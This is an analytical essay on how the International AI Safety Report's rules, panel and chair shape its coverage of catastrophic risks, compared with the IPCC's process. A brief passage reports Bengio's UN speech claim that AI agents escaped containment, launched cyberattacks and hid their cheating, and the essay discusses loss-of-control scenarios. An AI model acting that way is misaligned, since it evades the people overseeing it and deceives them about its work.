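# The Design of the International AI Safety Report and Its Effect on Catastrophic-Risk Content

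## The report, its mandate and the worry about dilution

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry and which methods reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Independent researchers write the text, and experts nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD comment on the drafts. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with help from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

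Documents shaped by dozens of governments are often broad and vague. The International AI Safety Report has several design features that might have prevented this. The hardest test of those features is the material on the worst outcomes: AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

### What the governments agreed

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, proposed the report on 26 October 2023, a week before his government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) called for a "State of AI Science" report by an expert panel nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit. He modelled the proposal on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He argued that countries had no shared understanding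 of the risks and could not hope to work together on them without one.

On 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the summit. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models of the day, which the summit called "frontier AI". It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and commits the signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but it does not mention a report. The report's mandate comes from a shorter UK government statement of 2 November, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), which says that the countries present had "agreed to support" such a document.

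It is a little unclear how much the other governments had committed to. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced that "the whole international community has agreed". The government made a milder claim to the UK Parliament, that the countries had welcomed a British initiative. Either way, the UK commissioned Bengio and supplied the secretariat. It later agreed to continue this arrangement until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). So the report had an international mandate, but the UK commissioned it. That probably mattered, because if thirty governments had negotiated over the chair and the terms of reference, they could have started bargaining over which subjects to cover before anyone had written a page.

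The statement of 2 November also limited the report to summarising existing research within a "narrowly defined scope". It would contain no new research or policy recommendations, and it was due before the next summit, about six months away. The original name, "State of the Science", reflected this task. On 1 February 2024, the UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The first full edition appeared under the present, shorter name.

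A summary of evidence may also have been the most that all the summit's participants could support. In its account of the summit, the UK government reported that only "a number of countries" joined the companies in agreeing to state-led testing of new models, and that participants postponed the more ambitious policy ideas to later summits.

The publications so far are:

- May 2024: the interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, with contributions from 75 experts, in time for the summit in Seoul.
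- January 2025: the first full report, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, with 96 experts, ahead of the summit in Paris.
- October 2025: the First Key Update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on new capabilities and what they imply for several risks.
- November 2025: the Second Key Update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.
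- February 2026: the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with over 100 experts, ahead of the summit in India.

The Key Updates are short publications released between full editions. Bengio added them because significant changes in AI can happen within months, sometimes weeks, and a yearly report cannot keep up.

### Two terms

The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The model behind ChatGPT is a familiar example. A program that only screens job applications is narrow AI, so the report does not cover its risks.

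Catastrophic-risk content here means the report's material on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define in the 2026 edition as scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The report has no chapter of that name. It puts cyberattacks and weapons under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and harms from wide deployment, such as job losses, under systemic risks. The definition used here is based on subject, not on the severity of any given case, so it includes cyberattacks even though most are nowhere near catastrophic, and it excludes mass unemployment even though an economist could reasonably call that a catastrophe.

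### How an agenda dilutes

Dilution is a subject's loss of space, precision or prominence when an agenda widens to satisfy more participants. It can happen without anyone intending it, because governments with different priorities each want their own subject covered in a document with limited room.

The report's forewords show the different priorities. In the interim edition, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for ways of reducing risk that would suit both developed and developing countries. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and called fair access to computing power and data essential. Both aims are reasonable, but covering them takes pages and time, and the interim report's writing team had half a year for everything. When reviewers spend a meeting on a chapter about unequal access to AI, they have less time for the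 one about pathogens.

Agreement is also scarce, though this is less visible. When many parties must accept a sentence, the easiest one to accept commits nobody to anything. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this happening with the UN's scientific panel on AI. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The resolution covered procedure rather than scientific findings, so it illustrates the pressure to be vague but doesn't show that this pressure would make a scientific review vague.

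The Bletchley Declaration shows that a broad text can include a strong passage on catastrophic risk if someone insists on it. Its first three paragraphs cover food security, biodiversity, the UN's development goals, human rights, fairness, privacy and many other topics, and they describe all of the listed concerns as critically important. The risks of frontier AI don't appear until the fourth paragraph, but that paragraph is the most specific in the document, and 28 countries accepted the word "catastrophic" in it.

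Catastrophic-risk content seems more exposed to this pressure than most subjects because the evidence for it is thinner. Scams and fabricated sexual images already have victims. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. A panel member who wanted less on loss of control could therefore make a respectable scientific argument for cutting it, whatever their motive, and the argument might be right. Cutting a section because its evidence is weak is good editing, but an outsider could not tell it from dilution.

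### The opposite worry

Many people in 2023 had the opposite complaint, that the AI Safety Summit's agenda was too narrow from the start. The UK government, as host, had focused the summit on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, in its *AI Safety Summit introduction*. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) had already left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

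Critics quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* suspected that the word "frontier" would benefit AI companies by pushing regulation into the future and leaving the products already on sale alone. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term". The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* called for work on AI's immediate effects on people's lives and livelihoods alongside work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

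The complaint is also geographical. The 2026 edition estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For a government in the second group, the pressing question may be whether its citizens will get useful AI at all. If the one scientific review that all these governments support gives the most prominence to the dangers of models that a handful of companies build, then a few rich countries have set the priorities for everyone.

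Evidence about coverage cannot settle this dispute. If catastrophic-risk content kept its place in every edition, people who worry about dilution would count that as success, while critics of the narrow agenda would say the original problem remained. Defenders of that agenda can reply that other bodies cover what the report leaves out. The founding statement of 2023 presented the report as a complement to work at the UN and the OECD, and the 2026 edition describes it as a complement to the UN's scientific panel. But this defence works only if those bodies produce something that governments read.

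### Four choices

The report's rules, which the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out, and the scope that Bengio adopted under them contain four choices that bear on dilution:

1. The report covers general-purpose AI and leaves narrow AI out.
2. The chair has the final say on the report's scope, its writers and its wording.
3. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and advises the chair.
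4. The report describes evidence and does not recommend policies.

These design features do not all have the same effect on dilution. The limited scope excludes whole subjects, and the chair's authority means that a government with an objection has to persuade Bengio. The panel lets governments' priorities in, but it is also a large part of why governments might regard the report as partly theirs, and a very sharp report would be of little use if they ignored it. The effect of the rule against recommendations is harder to guess. Governments presumably have less reason to fight over a sentence that doesn't tell them what to do, though a finding that a model could help a novice make a weapon has fairly obvious implications even without a recommendation. The rule came from outside the chair's office, since Bengio (2024) wrote in a blog post on the interim report that it made no policy recommendations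 "as requested".

Other designs would have allowed political control over the wording. At the IPCC, which was Sunak's model, governments must agree on each sentence of a summary. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a political council that could amend the report's language by a two-thirds vote, to secure political buy-in. On a council of thirty, twenty members could then rewrite a passage on loss of control, which even all thirty could not do under the rules Bengio works with.

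### What would count as evidence

Space is the easiest thing to measure. If the report's design choices prevented dilution, catastrophic-risk content should not have lost pages to other subjects from one edition to the next. Shares of the total can mislead, though, because the 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Each remaining subject therefore takes up a larger fraction of the risk chapter, even if its text did not grow.

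Detecting diluted wording requires reading closely to see whether a passage makes a specific claim. The 2026 edition says that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software, and that AI systems at the time of writing lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. Both statements are specific enough for a reader to check or dispute. If negotiation had replaced them with a remark that AI raises important security questions, the report would still mention the subject but would make no specific claim about it.

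Prominence matters separately from length because ministers read summaries. A subject can keep its fifteen pages at the back of the report and still be dropped from the key findings at the front.

The best test of dilution is whether passages survive objections. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. If a passage remains alongside a nominee's recorded dissent, readers can see that the chair's authority helped keep it in. An edition with no recorded dissent is much harder to interpret, because nobody may have objected, or the writers may have softened the text in advance to avoid objections.

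Even good results on all of these would not settle what caused them. The four choices were introduced together, under one chair, and there is no version of the International AI Safety Report with the same writers and a government veto to compare it with. Most of the governments involved had also just signed a declaration about catastrophic harm, so they may never have been inclined to dispute the subject. And a chair with final authority can cut material on catastrophic risk as easily as protect it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the office from the effect of the person who holds it.

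Meanwhile, AI itself kept changing. Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, strong enough that Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The First Key Update records that, over the following year, the length of software task that leading systems could complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours. The Second Key Update reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. After that, any competent review would have had more to report about biological weapons, whatever its rules.

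The design's effect is hard to infer from a section that became longer or firmer as evidence of the risk grew. Better evidence comes from passages that changed when the evidence barely did, and from passages that kept their wording after someone objected. The UN panel offers an outside comparison, but it differs from Bengio's report in scope, membership, rules and founding date, so a difference in content would be hard to attribute to any one of these.

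## The February 2024 rules on scope, wording and disputes

The rules for the International AI Safety Report consist of 33 short clauses. The UK government published them as "principles and procedures" on 1 February 2024, the same day it unveiled the Expert Advisory Panel. In its press release, the government named the IPCC as an inspiration. Like the IPCC, the report's process avoids policy recommendations, looks for consensus and lets people who still disagree put that on record. The main difference is who settles the wording when consensus fails.

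### What the chair controls

Clause 17 gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The panel advises him, but no clause lets anyone overrule him. These powers depend on each other, because a chair who controlled only the wording would be editing chapters whose topics and writers other people had chosen.

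Other clauses restrain the chair, at least on paper. Under Clause 4, reports should be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of the AI systems in scope, which can help or hurt catastrophic-risk content. The chair would have trouble calling a report comprehensive if it left out loss of control, but a panel member could also cite the clause to ask for a long section on copyright.

The clauses on evidence probably matter more. Clause 9 lets writers cite work that has not been peer reviewed if it is high quality. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) points out that researchers often publish important work on advanced AI outside peer review because the field moves so fast. If the rules had required peer-reviewed sources, the report would probably have contained less material on catastrophic risks even before any government objected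 to it.

Under clauses 8 and 10, writers should report where experts disagree and why, and acknowledge the limits of what they cite. They are therefore supposed to keep a contested claim and describe the disagreement. This helps a subject stay in the report, but it also gives writers a respectable reason to add caveats until little of the claim is left.

Clause 11 requires policy neutrality. A panel member can fairly cite it against a recommendation that governments regulate, but not as grounds for removing a finding.

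### Who sits on the panel

Under clause 23, the countries that attended the Bletchley summit each nominate a member, as does the UN. The chair has no power to choose or refuse them. The OECD has since gained a seat too. The UK government's July 2025 list of Bengio's panel has 33 seats, of which two were vacant. Sorted by job title, the other 31 members look like this:

| Where the member works | Members | Nominated by |
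|---|---|---|
| National governments and public agencies | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US |
| International organisations | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
| Companies | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| Hard to classify | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |

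At least 18 of the 31 members are officials, or 21 counting the Dutch, Rwandan and Ukrainian members, who work for bodies that advise on policy. The categories are rough. Italy's nominee, for example, is listed under a university in the interim report and under a government undersecretary's office a year later. The officials' jobs also vary. Canada sent its chief science adviser, and the American member in July 2025 was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce.

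The two company members are a little awkward because Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. But Japan had nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, and the rules left that choice to Japan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later suggested a stricter arrangement for the UN's panel, with a separate advisory council for industry and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group. The February 2024 rules have no such limit, only a general requirement in clause 7 to be open about contributors' interests.

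A government that nominates a panel member sees drafts early and can comment on them, which should make it harder for that government to dismiss the result as somebody else's report. The project gets a channel into each country. The July 2025 notice includes a request that members "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", and an official can presumably take a finding to a minister more easily than a professor can. The project also gets some authority from the panel's support. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026) described that edition as "backed by" the panel.

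Governments have no veto over the report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. This is a much smaller role than Bengio promised in February 2024, when he said the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing".

The UK government, by contrast, overstated the report's independence. Its page for the first full report by Bengio and colleagues claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Eighteen officials commenting on drafts have influence, though not control. The rules also do not specify whether a member speaks as an individual expert or on a government's instructions, so the chair may not always know which.

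### A panel member wants the loss-of-control section cut

A panel member might argue for cutting the section on loss of control on the grounds that current systems cannot cause such a loss, that the scenarios are speculative, and that readers in poorer countries need those pages for other subjects.

A panel member can best argue against including a section before anyone has drafted it. The chair, Bengio, decides the scope but takes advice on it, and in the interim report he thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". If the member persuades him, the section is never written, and readers can't tell that anyone considered it. Otherwise, he appoints writers to draft it.

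The panel then sees drafts. Clause 24 calls for the chair to preside over at least two meetings during the development of each report. The member raises the objection again, and the secretariat collates it with the other comments and coordinates the edits. Clause 31 then requires the chair and the secretariat to work towards consensus among the members.

The writers seem unlikely to delete the section at this stage, since other members presumably want it, but they could easily soften it. They could take a scenario out of the executive summary but leave it in the chapter, change "experts" to "some experts", or add a paragraph on why the risk may never arise. Some of these edits might improve the section. There would be no public record of the changes, because no clause requires the secretariat to publish drafts, comments or the writers' replies.

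If the member still wants the section removed, clause 32 leaves the decision to the chair. He can keep the section, shorten it or cut it, with no vote or appeal. He then shares a near-final version with the panel, and under clause 33 the member can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee used this option in the interim report, though on other subjects.

A determined member can therefore get the section deleted only by convincing the chair, but can get it softened by being persistent and reasonable in meetings. A chair who wants agreement as a deadline approaches has a strong incentive to make small concessions on wording, and he decides how far they go.

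### The same objection at the IPCC

Suppose the IPCC assessed AI and the objection came from a government. Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, a scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to prepare the report and agree on its scope and outline. If they settle on an outline that leaves out loss of control, the authors have to work within it. Bengio's panel, by contrast, can only advise at this stage.

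Governments also nominate candidate authors, but the elected officers of the relevant working group choose among them. After that, the scientists have a good deal of protection. Experts review the first draft, then governments and experts review a revised one, and each government sends a single set of comments. The lead authors remain responsible for their chapters. Governments accept the full report at the end without debating it line by line. If the outline included a chapter on loss of control, the chapter would probably stay much as its authors wrote it.

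Government delegates, by contrast, discuss every line of the summary for policymakers in a plenary session, with the scientists present. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, calls them the last chance to shape the report's writing. It says delegates care because the summary is the part that circulates most and its sentences end up in ministers' speeches.

Suppose the draft summary contains the sentence "AI systems could come to operate outside human control", and the objecting delegate asks to delete it. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors' participation ensures that any change is consistent with the underlying report. That should stop a delegate from inserting something false, but it is much less useful against omissions, because a summary can leave out a finding without contradicting the chapter that contains it. The authors and other governments can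 argue for the sentence, but the delegate may well get it shortened or further qualified.

Even at the IPCC, an objecting government has no absolute veto on paper. Under the IPCC's founding principles, members make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, they explain the differing views and record them on request. Clauses 31 to 33 of Bengio's rules set out nearly the same procedure, but they also let Bengio decide the text after consensus fails and before dissent is recorded. At the IPCC, the governments themselves judge whether consensus is out of reach, and until they do, the easiest way to finish is to concede something to the objector.

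In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week negotiating the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report and approved it the day before its release. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*, citing the only media outlet with access to the session, reports that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other major emitters and fossil fuel producers weakened the message. The IPCC also defines its summaries as policy-neutral, so a ban on recommendations doesn't stop governments from fighting over findings.

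The problem may extend beyond single sentences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, includes the claim that the IPCC has historically understated the pace of climate change. It links the IPCC's consensus-based structure to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates. The workshop's participants expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure, given the commercial and geopolitical interests involved. But political pressure may not be the only cause, since scientists' own caution could also produce low estimates.

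The IPCC defends line-by-line approval by saying it makes statements as "direct, clear and unambiguous as possible". This is plausible, because a delegate who has to defend a sentence at home will want to know exactly what it means. A government that has approved a sentence will also find it awkward to call it alarmist a year later. No government has approved any sentence of Bengio's report, so any government can disown the whole report.

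After accepting a report, the IPCC also publishes the drafts, review comments and authors' responses. A reader who suspected that someone had watered down a chapter could look up who asked for which changes. Bengio's rules call for an open process in general terms but include no requirement this specific, which makes it harder to detect whether someone has quietly softened the text.

The need for speed may explain the difference between the two designs as much as any wish to protect the science. The IPCC requires at least six weeks for its expert review and eight for its review by governments and experts together. Those 14 weeks are more than half the time available for the whole interim report. Pouget and colleagues put a typical IPCC cycle at five to seven years. The UK government would have had trouble fitting line-by-line approval into its timetable even if it had no view on dilution.

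### Independence against legitimacy

Pouget and Dennis's paper came out of a July 2024 workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. One of the limitations they listed was that the process was not wholly inclusive. It involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and the UK had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the chair full editorial control.

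The UK government disputes the first half of that, at least implicitly. Its page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues describes the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true. The government published the rules on the day it announced the panel, when it said the members were about to "set to work", so they can hardly have spent long negotiating them. More likely, the UK drafted the rules and the panel went along with them, before or after publication. That would be weak agreement, and it doesn't show that thirty governments would have chosen a chair with the final say if they had started without a draft.

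The paper's general argument is that scientific quality alone does not make governments accept a report. They also want to see their perspectives represented, and helping to draft the text gives them a stake in it. But their involvement slows the work and can dilute the findings, especially where the science is uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios. Loss of control is a clear example. The section on it most needs protection from governments, but would also benefit most from their endorsement, because the evidence alone won't convince a sceptic.

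Before Bletchley, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommended a clear buffer between the experts on an international AI commission and policymakers acting on national interests, but mentioned IPCC-style approval as an option if legitimacy was the primary concern. The UK chose the buffer over IPCC-style approval.

Pouget and colleagues would split the work in two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and another body would publish a narrow report on advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would have editorial control of the narrow report, and policymakers might only endorse the list of questions. This looks a lot like what Bengio already runs, except that a group of academics would hold his authority and the project would have a permanent home and wider participation. So their objection to the chair's editorial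 control is mostly that one government gave it to one person. They would still not give governments control over the text of the narrow report.

They also describe the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which resembles Bengio's report more closely than the IPCC does. Its scientists study exposure to radiation. Governments commission its reports, supply data and review drafts, but do not approve the text. The UN General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some standing.

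Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR avoids economic benefits and safety standards and has only 31 member countries. Bengio's panel has about as many countries, but its subject changes every few months and a great deal of money depends on it. The General Assembly also doesn't acknowledge his report. The report is presented at a summit, which is a weaker endorsement, and the summit's host can decide how much attention to give it.

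The trade-off between legitimacy and independence isn't strict, however. Government nominees who comment without voting seem to add a little legitimacy and reduce independence only modestly. Publishing their comments and the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, might add a little more legitimacy without giving any government extra power over the text, though some officials would then be less frank.

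### What the rules leave unprotected

The rules protect the text from the panel. They do much less to protect the project from the governments that sustain it.

The rules do not mention funding. The UK's promise to keep running the secretariat is a separate commitment, which a later government could drop or interpret narrowly. A minister who disliked the chapter on loss of control could cut the budget instead of disputing the text. That would mean fewer writers and a thinner report, and no one could file a differing view about the cut.

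The rules also leave the secretariat room to influence the report. It advises the chair on whom to appoint to the writing group, convenes the panel, collates comments, coordinates edits and advises on making the text suitable for a policy audience. None of this lets it overrule the chair, but he has limited time, and whoever summarises thirty sets of comments can affect which ones he notices. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, Bengio's institute.

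There is no sign that the secretariat has used this position to weaken anything. Pouget and colleagues considered the UK institute's expertise a significant benefit to the interim report. The institute exists to study the risks of advanced AI, so any bias it has could easily favour catastrophic-risk content. Such a bias would help that content survive, but this would not be a result of the four design choices.

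Under Clause 3, the process should be open, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". Governments classify information about biological weapons and cyberattacks far more readily than information about job losses, so this exception mostly affects catastrophic-risk content.

The rules also define the chair's powers but not who appoints him, how long he serves, or on what grounds anyone could remove him. The UK government (2025) announced in January 2025 that Bengio would continue as chair "for 2025". A chair who needs renewal each year is less secure than clause 17 suggests. The UK could follow every clause and still replace him with someone who considered loss of control a distraction, and that person would have all the same powers.

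Finally, any government can decline to take part, because participation depends on nominations and no clause obliges a country to make one. Australia's seat was empty in July 2025, apparently for no significant reason, and Liming Zhu of the national research agency CSIRO represented the country for the 2026 edition, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The United States is missing from that edition's list of nominating countries, a more serious absence because American companies lead the technology the report covers.

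This freedom gives large countries some leverage outside the dispute procedure. A nominee could privately tell the chair that the government will withhold its name unless a passage changes. The rules would allow the chair to refuse, but he would risk losing the participation of a country whose companies build the systems in question. The same threat from a country with no large AI companies would matter much less. Panel members may therefore have quite unequal influence, even though they are formally equal and none has a veto.

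### Whether the rules changed for 2026

The UK government wrote the rules for a single report. Clause 14 calls for a review and an update before any further reports, and clause 15 limits the clauses after it to the interim and full versions of the first report. Read literally, the rules on the chair's final authority, the panel's advisory role and the dispute procedure all lapsed before work on the 2026 edition began.

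No revised version seems to have replaced the February 2024 rules. The update log on the UK government's page for the rules shows one change since publication, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. A later or unpublished revision is possible, particularly because the project has moved to its own website.

Little seems to have changed in practice. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still give the chair "ultimate responsibility", and the panel still reviews a draft, with the writers and chair incorporating feedback "where appropriate". They say the writers, led by the chair, jointly have "full discretion" over the content. The interim report used almost the same phrase while clause 17 was in force, so it probably doesn't mean that Bengio has handed power to his writers. But their short account of the process does not mention the right to record a differing view. If that right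 lapsed with the old rules, the lack of printed dissent in 2026 would not be evidence that the panel agreed.

The 2026 edition also fits poorly with clause 4, which did not lapse because it comes before the cut-off in clause 15. Clause 4 calls for comprehensive coverage of the risks of whatever AI systems are in scope. Bengio dropped some subjects, such as bias and privacy, that are plainly risks of general-purpose AI. He wrote that he had narrowed the focus to "emerging risks" after extensive consultation. Either someone revised the clause, or he treated comprehensiveness as an aim he could set aside for good reasons. That flexibility helped catastrophic-risk content in 2026.

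## Yoshua Bengio as a chair with final authority

The chair has final authority over the report's scope, writers and wording under its rules, so the choice of chair matters a good deal. Bengio, the chair, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio and Hinton have since warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, an idea LeCun dismisses.

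### A minister's choice

British documents differ slightly on who chose Bengio. The UK government's press release at the end of the Bletchley summit said that countries had agreed he would lead the work, while its formal statement of the same day said that the UK, as host, had commissioned him. The clearest account is *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for the report. It calls him "a direct Ministerial Appointment" and records that the Secretary of State had agreed to extend his term by 12 months. So one British minister could appoint him, and could presumably also decline to renew his term.

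Once appointed, Bengio had a lot of freedom. He was not a British official, and he kept his position at the Université de Montréal. In his forewords to the interim report and the first full edition, he wrote that the UK had agreed the scientists writing the report "should have complete independence". The rules confirm that independence over the text, but not over funding or his own reappointment.

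The UK paid for much of the work through Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Mila received a £200,000 government contract in August 2024 and another £720,000 from DSIT for the 2026 edition, both without competition. DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that contracting them through his institute would create a direct link. An official who disliked a passage on biological weapons therefore couldn't pressure its writer as an employer. But a writer who found the loss-of-control section overblown would have been arguing with the founder of the institute that held the contract. Many of the writers had jobs at universities and research groups elsewhere, which probably limited any pressure to defer to him.

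### What he has said in public

Bengio's views were well known before his appointment. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an interview with The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, the day after the Bletchley summit, he repeated his call for governments to license advanced models and said the report would improve policymakers' understanding of the risks.

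Bengio continued to warn about extreme risks while he was chair. After the interim report came out, he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people were still not taking these risks seriously enough. He argued that uncertainty about the future calls for the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of proof does not excuse inaction when the possible harm is severe.

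Bengio's mood has varied more than his policies. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a striking shift towards optimism and connected it to research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI. In an interview the next month for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he spoke as a researcher and not as chair. He said that growing evidence of risk made him more hopeful about cooperation, and that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

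By September Bengio sounded much more alarmed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He called the dangers "real and imminent", while accepting that the future remained uncertain and debated. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. He wanted governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, and he wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe before training or deploying it.

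Bengio supported licensing in November 2023 and again almost three years later. The British government knew his position when it appointed him, and his concerns matched the agenda it had set for its summit. If catastrophic-risk content has done well under Bengio, that may be partly because the UK picked a chair who was already concerned about such risks.

### The charge of partiality

A chair with a known position could bias the report without including any false sentences. He could pick writers who find a scenario plausible and give that scenario its own section. He could write "experts disagree" where another chair would have written "most experts doubt". Each decision would be easy to defend, and readers would have no other chair's version to compare with the report.

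Named critics who accuse Bengio of having done this are hard to find. The closest criticism from inside the project is a differing view in the interim report from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He did not blame the chair or single out loss of control. Pouget and colleagues, who complained about editorial control, objected more to the arrangement than to how Bengio used it.

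The most detailed criticism concerns Bengio's other jobs. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) asks who checks how Bengio's roles interact when each institution has approved only its own part. He addresses the question to the institutions and does not allege that Bengio biased the report.

A critic could cite at least one passage, the claim in the interim report's conclusion that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing AI's risks. This is close to a recommendation, in a report that was supposed to make none, and it relies on the same principle that Bengio defended in his essay. It doesn't prove much, because many people accept the principle, any of the writers could have proposed the sentence, and calling for research and consensus is much milder than calling for licensing. But a chair who was strict about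 policy neutrality would probably have cut it.

### The disclaimer

Both the interim report and the first full edition carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments involved. The same paragraph gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report. These statements are compatible because an editor can be responsible for a text he would have written differently. The disclaimer helps a government support the report without endorsing Bengio's views on licensing, but it doesn't show that his views had no influence.

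Comparing the report with what Bengio was saying at about the same time is more informative. The interim report describes the likelihood of AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as a matter of debate among researchers. In his blog post introducing it, Bengio wrote that AI progress trends "could plateau at any moment" or could accelerate. His later essay is more urgent than either. So the published text was more moderate than its chair, either because he held himself back or because his colleagues held him back.

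The Security Council speech is less useful for this comparison. It is much stronger on loss of control than the 2026 edition, but Bengio gave it seven months later and relied on incidents from the months just before the speech.

A disclaimer also does little for people who only hear about the report. DSIT's notice makes the chair responsible for promoting it to policymakers, at conferences and in the media. The public face of a policy-neutral report is therefore a man who campaigns for a particular policy, which is likely to confuse people. When Bengio presented the first full edition in Paris, he also warned about the race between AI companies. Free Malaysia Today then claimed, in a photo caption in *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), that the report had "pushed for tighter regulations", which it had not. Bengio can reduce the problem by saying which role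 he is speaking in, as he did with Transformer, but he can't control how journalists report what he says.

### The sceptics on the team

The other reply to the charge is that Bengio's team included people who openly doubt catastrophic claims. The best known are probably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. Narayanan was a senior adviser to both the interim report and the first full edition, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the full edition. A few months after that edition appeared, they argued that AI is a "normal" technology comparable to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), so working with Bengio had evidently not changed their minds.

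According to Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor led the section on open models, which outsiders can download and modify. He argued there for measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. His example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help malicious actors create a biological weapon. All the information was also on Wikipedia, Kapoor said, so the exercise did not show that the model had added any danger. This is one of the main sceptical arguments about AI and biological weapons, and Bengio let one of its advocates lead the section where it matters a lot.

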